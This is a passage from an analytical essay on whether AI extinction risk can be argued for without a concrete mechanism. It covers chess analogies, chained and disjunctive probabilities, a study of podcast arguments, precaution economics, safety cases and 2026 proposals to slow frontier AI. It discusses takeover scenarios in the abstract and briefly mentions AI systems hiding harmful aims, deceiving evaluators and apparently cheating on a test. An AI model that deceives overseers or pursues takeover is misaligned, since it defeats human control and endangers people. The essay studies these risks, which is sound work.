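In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the demand for steps by updating the Deep Blue comparison to the chess program Stockfish 17. They could easily predict that Stockfish would beat them, but not how. Yudkowsky made the same point in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, about a friend driving him to the airport. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident enough of reaching the airport to get into the car.

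These examples show that it can be reasonable to expect an outcome without knowing the steps. But the chess prediction is safe for reasons that may not apply to AI. Everyone knows that Stockfish's goal is to win, the rules are fixed, and both players start with the same pieces. There is also a long record of results, and according to the blog Windows on Theory, even the best players can no longer compete meaningfully with software on an ordinary laptop.

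*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a chess game in which the program AlphaZero plays a grandmaster but starts without its queen. AlphaZero has an Elo rating of about 3,500, and a grandmaster might have 2,500. If a pawn is worth about 200 points, starting without a queen would lower AlphaZero's rating by around 2,000, to 1,500. Under the Elo formula, the grandmaster should then score more than 99 per cent of the points. This estimate is extrapolated from the value of one pawn, and a program that had practised without a queen might do much better. Still, the example shows that superhuman skill need not overcome every disadvantage.

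An AI system on computers that people own and guard has no hands and no legal rights, so it is also like a player who starts without some important pieces. Nobody knows how large a handicap its intelligence could overcome. The comparison also doesn't establish what the system would aim for, since Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that a smarter system will more predictably reach "whatever destination" it steers towards. If an AI system did want power, and were much better than people at gaining it from its actual starting position, people should expect to lose even if they couldn't say how, but each of those two conditions still needs its own argument.

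### Why one story is less likely than the claim behind it

Critics who ask for steps usually get a detailed story and then find holes in it. Such a story can never be more probable than the general claim it illustrates. A security manager may be fairly sure that someone will steal her company's customer data in the next ten years, yet think it very unlikely that a cleaner will copy it from a laptop in March. If she learned that the company had no cleaners, her general forecast would barely change. Similarly, proving that the pandemic in the Sable story could not work would refute one story among many.

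However, the manager's confidence comes from records of thefts at other companies, and no such records exist for extinction by AI. People have to estimate its probability from the routes they can describe, plus an allowance for those they can't. If critics found a fatal flaw in every known route, only that allowance would be left, and anyone who still thought the risk was high would have to explain why the allowance should be large.

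### Chains, alternatives and the multiple-stage fallacy

Sceptics often describe the danger as a chain in which every step must succeed. People who fear it often describe alternatives, any one of which would be enough. If a chain has six steps and each is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability of the whole chain is

0.7⁶ ≈ 12%

If there are five independent routes and each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one does is

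1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

Six likely steps and five very unlikely routes thus give almost the same answer.

Yudkowsky warns about a misuse of the first calculation that he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. At 50 per cent per stage, Trump's chance would have been below 2 per cent, and he won. Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). It identifies three errors:

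- People don't adjust enough for the earlier stages having happened. A candidate who has already won four stages must be stronger than he first seemed.
- They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can push the total towards zero by listing more stages.

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replies that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier ones and knew of no significant alternative route. He had also wanted cryonics to work. He accepts that it is hard to fully imagine a surprising success, but still thinks the method is useful. For example, businesses forecast sales by multiplying the proportions of customers who reach each step, which works better than guessing the total.

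The multiplication is correct, so any error must be in the list of stages or in the probabilities. Nobody can measure those probabilities for an AI takeover the way businesses can measure theirs. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on LessWrong, claims that the method systematically gives answers that are too low for questions like this one. That could happen if early steps revealed that AI was more capable than expected, making later steps more likely. If the six probabilities rose steadily from 70 to 95 per cent, the overall probability would be 31 per cent. But early steps might also alarm people into acting, making later steps less likely. If the probabilities fell steadily from 70 to 45 per cent, the overall probability would be about 3 per cent.

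The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake of listing many alternatives and overestimating each. Twenty independent routes at 2 per cent each give a total of 33 per cent. At 0.5 per cent each, the total is less than 10 per cent, and few people can tell by intuition whether 2 or 0.5 is right. The economist Tyler Cowen suspects a similar bias. He writes that people become more pessimistic the longer they think about the future from scratch, because destroying is easier than creating. He also objects that "no one can foresee those futures". Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes him and disputes that this uncertainty means everything will be fine.

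Routes can also share a barrier, in which case they are not independent. For example, an AI system might need to run without human maintenance whether it used a disease or a poisonous gas. In each row of the table, five routes each have a 2 per cent chance.

| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 9.6% |
| All need the AI to pass one barrier (10% likely), after which each has an independent 20% chance | 6.7% |
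| They all succeed or all fail together | 2% |

In a chain, by contrast, shared causes raise the probability that every step succeeds. If one ability, such as skill at deception, decided all six steps, they would succeed or fail together, and the chain would have the same 70 per cent probability as each step, instead of the 12 per cent it would have if the steps were independent. Anyone who estimates the danger therefore has to consider what the steps and routes have in common as well as how many there are.

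### When nobody knows of an attack

In security engineering, a designer who can't think of an attack has not shown that a system is safe, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the designer missed. *Why They Disagree* analyses the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, some of whom apply this reasoning to AI. One points out that a complex system needs many things to go right and fails if any one of them goes wrong. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that software controlling a superintelligence would have to have no bugs at all.

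This is a good reply to a developer who claims to have proved a system safe, but a poor argument that catastrophe is likely. Engineers distrust untested software because so much software has turned out to have flaws, but there is no similar record of AI systems overpowering humanity. A flaw also matters only if something exploits it, so the argument again depends on the system's aims. Engineers also learn from failed attacks, which is one reason companies pay people to try to break into their systems.

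Bayes's rule shows how much a failed search should change someone's mind. Suppose the chance that the risk is real was 10 per cent before the search. If it is real, the search has a 60 per cent chance of failing anyway, because the method may be beyond the searchers. If it isn't real, the search has a 95 per cent chance of failing, and in the other 5 per cent of cases the searchers are convinced by a route that would not work. After a failed search, the probability that the risk is real is

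(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.915 ≈ 6.6%

The failed search lowers the original probability by about a third. If the search had found a convincing route, the probability would have risen to 47 per cent. The table shows how both results depend on the searchers' chance of missing a real danger.

| Chance of failure if the risk is real | Probability after a failed search | Probability after an apparent success |
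|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

If the chess argument is right, searchers would probably miss a superintelligence's plan, so a failed search should not reassure us much. But defenders who dismiss failed searches for this reason can't then treat a plausible scenario as strong evidence. In the last row, the search is equally likely to fail whether or not the risk is real, so neither finding a route nor failing to find one should change our estimate of the risk.

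More searches would help if they were independent. Five failures in the 60 per cent case would reduce the probability from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. But researchers with similar training tend to miss the same things, so the fifth failure would add less evidence than the first. RAND's search found a physically possible route to extinction but not how an AI would carry it out, so it was neither a clear failure nor a clear success.

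### Which steps people name

*Why They Disagree* analysed interviews from one podcast, Lex Fridman's, to find out what each side argues. The first version, from December 2025, covered 463 episodes, and a September 2026 revision covered 491. Two AI models separately broke each guest's reasoning into conclusions and premises, and a third compared the results and settled on a final version. The models labelled each premise as a fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value judgement. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs to find the first premise on which the two sides disagreed.

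The revised study lists 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic causal paths on extinction risk. The table groups them by the question they answer, and the numbers in brackets show how many arguments used them.

| Question | Optimistic paths | Pessimistic paths |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly could AI gain decisive abilities? | 8 (21) | 5 (35) |
| Can people engineer its aims and keep control? | 12 (29) | 8 (35) |
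| Is the danger human misuse or AI acting on its own? | 2 (12) | 7 (16) |
| Would AI protect humanity or replace it? | 7 (20) | 6 (16) |
| Is it too early for precautions, or already late? | 9 (19) | 6 (13) |
| Total | 38 (101) | 32 (115) |

The most common pessimistic path, which appears in 14 arguments, is a short form of the classic argument, in which a misaligned superintelligence displaces humans because most possible goals have no place for us. This path includes no weapon or other physical means, so the critics' description of it is fair. But only three of the optimists' 101 arguments are mainly about missing mechanisms or unfalsifiable claims. In ten others, optimists argue that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, and in eight, that the real danger is human misuse.

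Some optimistic scenarios have gaps too. In three arguments, advanced AI systems leave us alone because they lose interest, or protect us because they find us interesting. Another guest reasons that beings with vastly different abilities have no conflicting interests, which is hard to reconcile with the harm humans have done to gorillas.

In 7,477 pairs of arguments, the first disagreement was over a causal claim in 40 per cent of cases and a forecast in 26 per cent. Facts made up 39 per cent of all premises but only 19 per cent of first disagreements. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, expects AGI to develop gradually and become safe through steady improvement, as jet engines did. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can adequately control a superintelligence. They could agree on every fact about today's models and still disagree about whether such control is possible. The researchers trace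 many of these disputes to whether people can design an AI system's behaviour or whether dangerous behaviour will emerge that its designers did not foresee.

Value judgements caused 1 per cent of the first splits in the original study and 11 per cent in the revised one, while definitions fell from 17 per cent to 4. The revision used more episodes and newer AI models, so these smaller categories may depend heavily on how the models label premises. Causal claims and forecasts were important in both versions. However, podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the researchers did not judge whether any argument was sound.

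### What would count for or against each side

According to the original version of the study, experiments or simulations could test whether regulation works or whether people could manage a catastrophe. They could only partly answer whether people can keep control of a more intelligent system. Evidence would help least in deciding whether danger is inherent in advanced AI.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the simple theoretical model treats AI as single-mindedly pursuing one narrow goal, but that real models have turned out differently, according to *on the adolescence of technology*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay. That experience makes the paperclip maximiser less realistic, but it only slightly weakens Carlsmith's argument, which does not need a perfect maximiser.

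The most useful observations are those that one side expects much more than the other.

| Observation | How it would count |
|---|---|
| More capable systems misbehave less, even when they cannot tell that people are watching | Against the risk |
| Systems hide harmful aims in ordinary use, without researchers creating the situation | For the risk |
| Researchers can read a system's aims from its internal workings and correctly predict its behaviour in new situations | Against the claim that its aims are unknowable. The effect on the risk depends on the aims |
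| Independent teams with AI assistance keep failing to find a route to takeover | Weakly against the risk |
| Machines maintain power stations and chip factories without people | For the risk, because many routes share this barrier |

Both sides would need to state their predictions in advance. Otherwise, defenders can explain good behaviour as deception, and critics can explain bad behaviour as an ordinary human failing that the system copied. The break-in at Hugging Face can be read as either an early step towards takeover or cheating on a test.

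Researchers could also test the chess argument by setting AI systems against human teams in simulated contests over money, information and computers, and increasing the humans' advantage until they reliably won. If a small advantage were enough even against the most capable models, the game without a queen would be a good comparison. If people needed a much larger advantage against each new generation of models, that would be evidence that they might eventually lose, even if they could not say how.

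## How much caution does an uncertain mechanism justify?

People insure their homes without knowing how a fire would start. They weigh the price of the policy against the size of the loss and the chance that it happens. The same reasoning suggests that a danger as bad as extinction could justify expensive precautions even if it is unlikely and nobody can describe how it would come about. On this argument, a precaution is worth taking if

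risk × share of the risk it removes × loss > cost of the precaution

Suppose a law slowed AI development enough to remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, but also delayed new medicines, so that 5 million more people died. With 8 billion lives at stake, the law would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if the risk were above 0.625 per cent (5 million ÷ 800 million). The table applies this test to estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected in a tournament in late 2022.

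| Estimate | Risk | Expected lives saved | Worth 5 million lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AI expert | 3% | 24 million | Yes |
| Superforecaster at the 75th percentile | 1% | 8 million | Yes |
| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | 3 million | No |
| AI expert at the 25th percentile | 0.25% | 2 million | No |

The answer depends equally on how much of the risk the law would remove. If it removed a fifth instead of a tenth, it would also pass the test for the median superforecaster. We can't get that fraction from an estimate of p(doom), which is only the probability of a disaster.

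### Tiny probabilities and the costs of caution

The calculation goes wrong when the loss becomes almost unlimited. Some people count everyone who might ever live among the victims of extinction. With 100 quadrillion potential victims, the same law would save 10 million lives on average even if the risk were one in a billion. Nobody can tell a risk of one in a billion from a risk of zero, so anyone could justify almost any sacrifice by inventing a danger too unlikely to rule out. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

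Invented probabilities can also support the opposite policy. Someone could claim a one-in-a-billion chance that the law would lead to extinction, perhaps by delaying a vaccine against a future plague. That is ten times the risk the law removes, so the calculation would favour repealing it.

This is a good reason to ignore one-in-a-billion dangers, but a weak reason to ignore a risk of 1 or 5 per cent. At those levels, the law passes the test even if we count only people alive today.

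Caution also has more ordinary drawbacks. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion, accept that one could bring medical cures forward by years. OpenAI said in August 2026 that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", meaning research on the most advanced models. Rules that only the richest companies could afford to follow would leave fewer companies with the best AI. That could make an AI-enabled coup easier, so a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

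### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments should do something about existential risk, but they don't think anyone can give a reliable probability for it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic.

**Inductive estimates** come from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and a different set of records might change the answer by 20 per cent. For extinction by AI, forecasters have used the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

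**Deductive estimates** come from a trusted model of how something works. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, so they can estimate how often a huge one occurs. Physicists can calculate how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated the computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not help predict loss of control.

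Subjective estimates rest on a forecaster's judgement. In the 2022 tournament, people with relevant expertise spent months trying to persuade each other, and few changed their minds. The 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was 12 per cent, at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation of the kind anyone might offer.

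Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records on other questions can't show whom to trust on this one. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1 per cent. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. The method therefore barely penalises a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers, but one who gave a probability of zero to something that then happened could never recover.

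That argument works for overall scores, but counting how many of the forecast events happen is an easier way to catch the exaggeration. If a forecaster gave a probability of 1 per cent to each of 1,000 independent events, about ten should happen. If none did, the forecaster would almost certainly be overestimating the chance of rare events. The stronger objection is that even a perfect result on this test might not carry over to AI, because extinction by AI is so unlike anything on which forecasters have been tested.

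Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't enough. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates of the risk and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk.

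### A decision without an estimate

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked whether uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it. He agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

A government has to decide whether to act even if it refuses to estimate the risk. If it rejects the imaginary law because of its cost, it is behaving as if the risk were below 0.625 per cent. Judging whether the risk is above or below that threshold may be easier than estimating it exactly. Someone who put the risk between 2 and 20 per cent would know enough to support the law, while someone whose range was 0.01 to 5 per cent, which spans the threshold, would not.

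Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of evidence falls on people who want to limit others' freedom, not on those who want to leave them alone. That principle is reasonable when the people who take a risk are the ones who bear it, but it is harder to apply to a technology that might kill people who never agreed to its development.

### Who should have to prove what?

Two rules for assigning the burden of proof lead to different kinds of mistakes. One requires critics to show a plausible mechanism for disaster before a government may restrict developers. The other requires developers to show that a system is safe before they proceed.

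| Rule | If the system is dangerous | If the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Critics must show a mechanism | It goes ahead unless someone finds the mechanism in time | It goes ahead, unless critics convince the government of a danger that isn't real |
| Developers must show safety | The government stops it, unless a faulty safety argument succeeds | It waits until the developer can make a convincing argument |

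The first rule works well when failures are small enough to learn from. A factory accident, for example, reveals a mechanism that the government can write a regulation to address. The rule works badly if the first clear demonstration of the danger leaves no chance to respond. The second rule limits that danger, but it could delay useful systems for years.

The critique of extinction probabilities affects both rules. If nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, critics can't prove it is high and developers can't prove it is low. Strictly applied, the first rule would then stop nothing and the second would stop everything, so the outcome would depend entirely on who had the burden of proof.

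Other industries have a practical form of the second rule, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It doesn't have to show that the risk is zero. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers argue that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The simplest such argument is that a system is completely unable to cause one, but that argument stops working as systems grow more capable.

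OpenAI proposed applying this idea to training in September 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though OpenAI admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

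Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

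This moves the burden of proof to the developer but still lets the developer judge whether it has met that burden. A manager with a veto may hesitate to use it when a rival is about to release a better model. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted the proposal would be enough but thought fully implementing it would be a huge improvement on current practice.

Developers can also overlook routes to disaster, so a safety case is more convincing if it doesn't depend on a complete list of them. For example, developers could show that the system lacks some ability that every serious route would need.

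### Measures for a fast and a slow takeoff

Nobody knows how quickly AI will improve, so the most useful precautions are those that would help whether that happens quickly or slowly. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer or restrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that several of them work for AI companies but wrote in a personal capacity.

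The table gives some of their proposals and what each could contribute.

| Proposal | In a fast takeoff | In a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside AI companies, and regular reports on automation and the pace of progress | Could give governments their only early warning | Could show that stricter rules are unnecessary |
| A speed limit on the growth of capabilities | Gives people time to test systems and respond | Rarely applies if progress stays below the limit |
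| The ability to shut down risky experiments | Has to exist beforehand, since there would be no time to build it | Useful as a last resort |
| International agreements, and tools to verify them | Need years of preparation | Could ease the pressure to automate faster than rivals |
| Emergency plans, and ways for citizens to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI | Reduce the harm, if they are ready in time | Help against misuse and the abuse of power |

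The case for auditing and emergency planning is strongest. They are fairly cheap, and a government would want them even if it thought extinction impossible, which is the test Narayanan and Kapoor set. Building the means to stop an experiment also costs much less than stopping one. Chan and colleagues want that option ready because "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins.

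A speed limit is harder to design because it needs a measure of speed. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values. A company could stay within a badly chosen limit while its systems became much more dangerous.

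Most of these measures would do little about gradual disempowerment, which hardly depends on the speed of research. The proposals on unlawful uses of AI are more relevant, but they depend on citizens who discover an abuse still having enough power to end it.

### The dispute over slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei followed his earlier call for a slowdown with five principles for a law. Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. A new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it helped to develop its successors. The law could block training or deployment if capabilities passed certain levels without matching improvements in safety.

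Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. In Ord's terms, the wait would set a minimum generation time. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. But the wait would not limit how much each generation improved, so one very large jump could still be dangerous.

He opposes a complete pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that last claim.

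Others reject even a slowdown. President Trump argues that China could catch up and that strict rules could hold back American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The strength of this argument depends on the size of the American lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth of a 12-month lead or a quarter of a six-month one. If a 90-day wait delayed every new model by the full 90 days, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations of models.

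Amodei proposes protecting the lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, along with Chinese access to foreign data centres. That makes his position consistent, but it means the slowdown depends on the controls working. A verified agreement with China would remove more of the pressure to race, though it would take longer to negotiate.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop AI. According to Freedom Bunker, he also expects rules for the leading companies to let them shape the law and keep out newcomers. Anthropic would be among the companies to benefit, so its interest in such rules deserves scrutiny. The objection is a reason to limit the regulator's powers and let courts review its decisions, but it would count equally against most regulation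 of dangerous industries.

Some politicians think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. With a ban, governments would not have to decide what pace of AI development is safe, but they would still have to recognise in advance which systems would be superintelligent.

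OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took a position between these. Within hours of Amodei's essay, they proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. People could raise these limits as safety methods improved, and at each limit companies would have to show adequate safeguards. The proposal extends the rule behind safety cases from single training runs to levels of capability. InfoCom reports that it left open who would enforce the limits.

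### What had changed by December 2026

Companies adopted some precautions voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and held back a model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators. It also postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January and was prepared to extend the delay, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). However, Anthropic's own waiting period was only 14 days, and safety research was exempt.

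Cooperation between companies and governments had advanced less. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluation, and the United States had agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to create a shared standards body by early 2027.

Some legal requirements already existed, and OpenAI had published a framework in May explaining how its practices fitted California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. But the waiting period and the power to block training were still proposals in the United States. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside his own company.

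Voluntary precautions are easiest to abandon when they start to hurt the company taking them. OpenAI said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Amodei warned that a single company breaking its commitments could endanger the public. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that lawmakers were preparing to debate AI rules again when the new Congress met in January.
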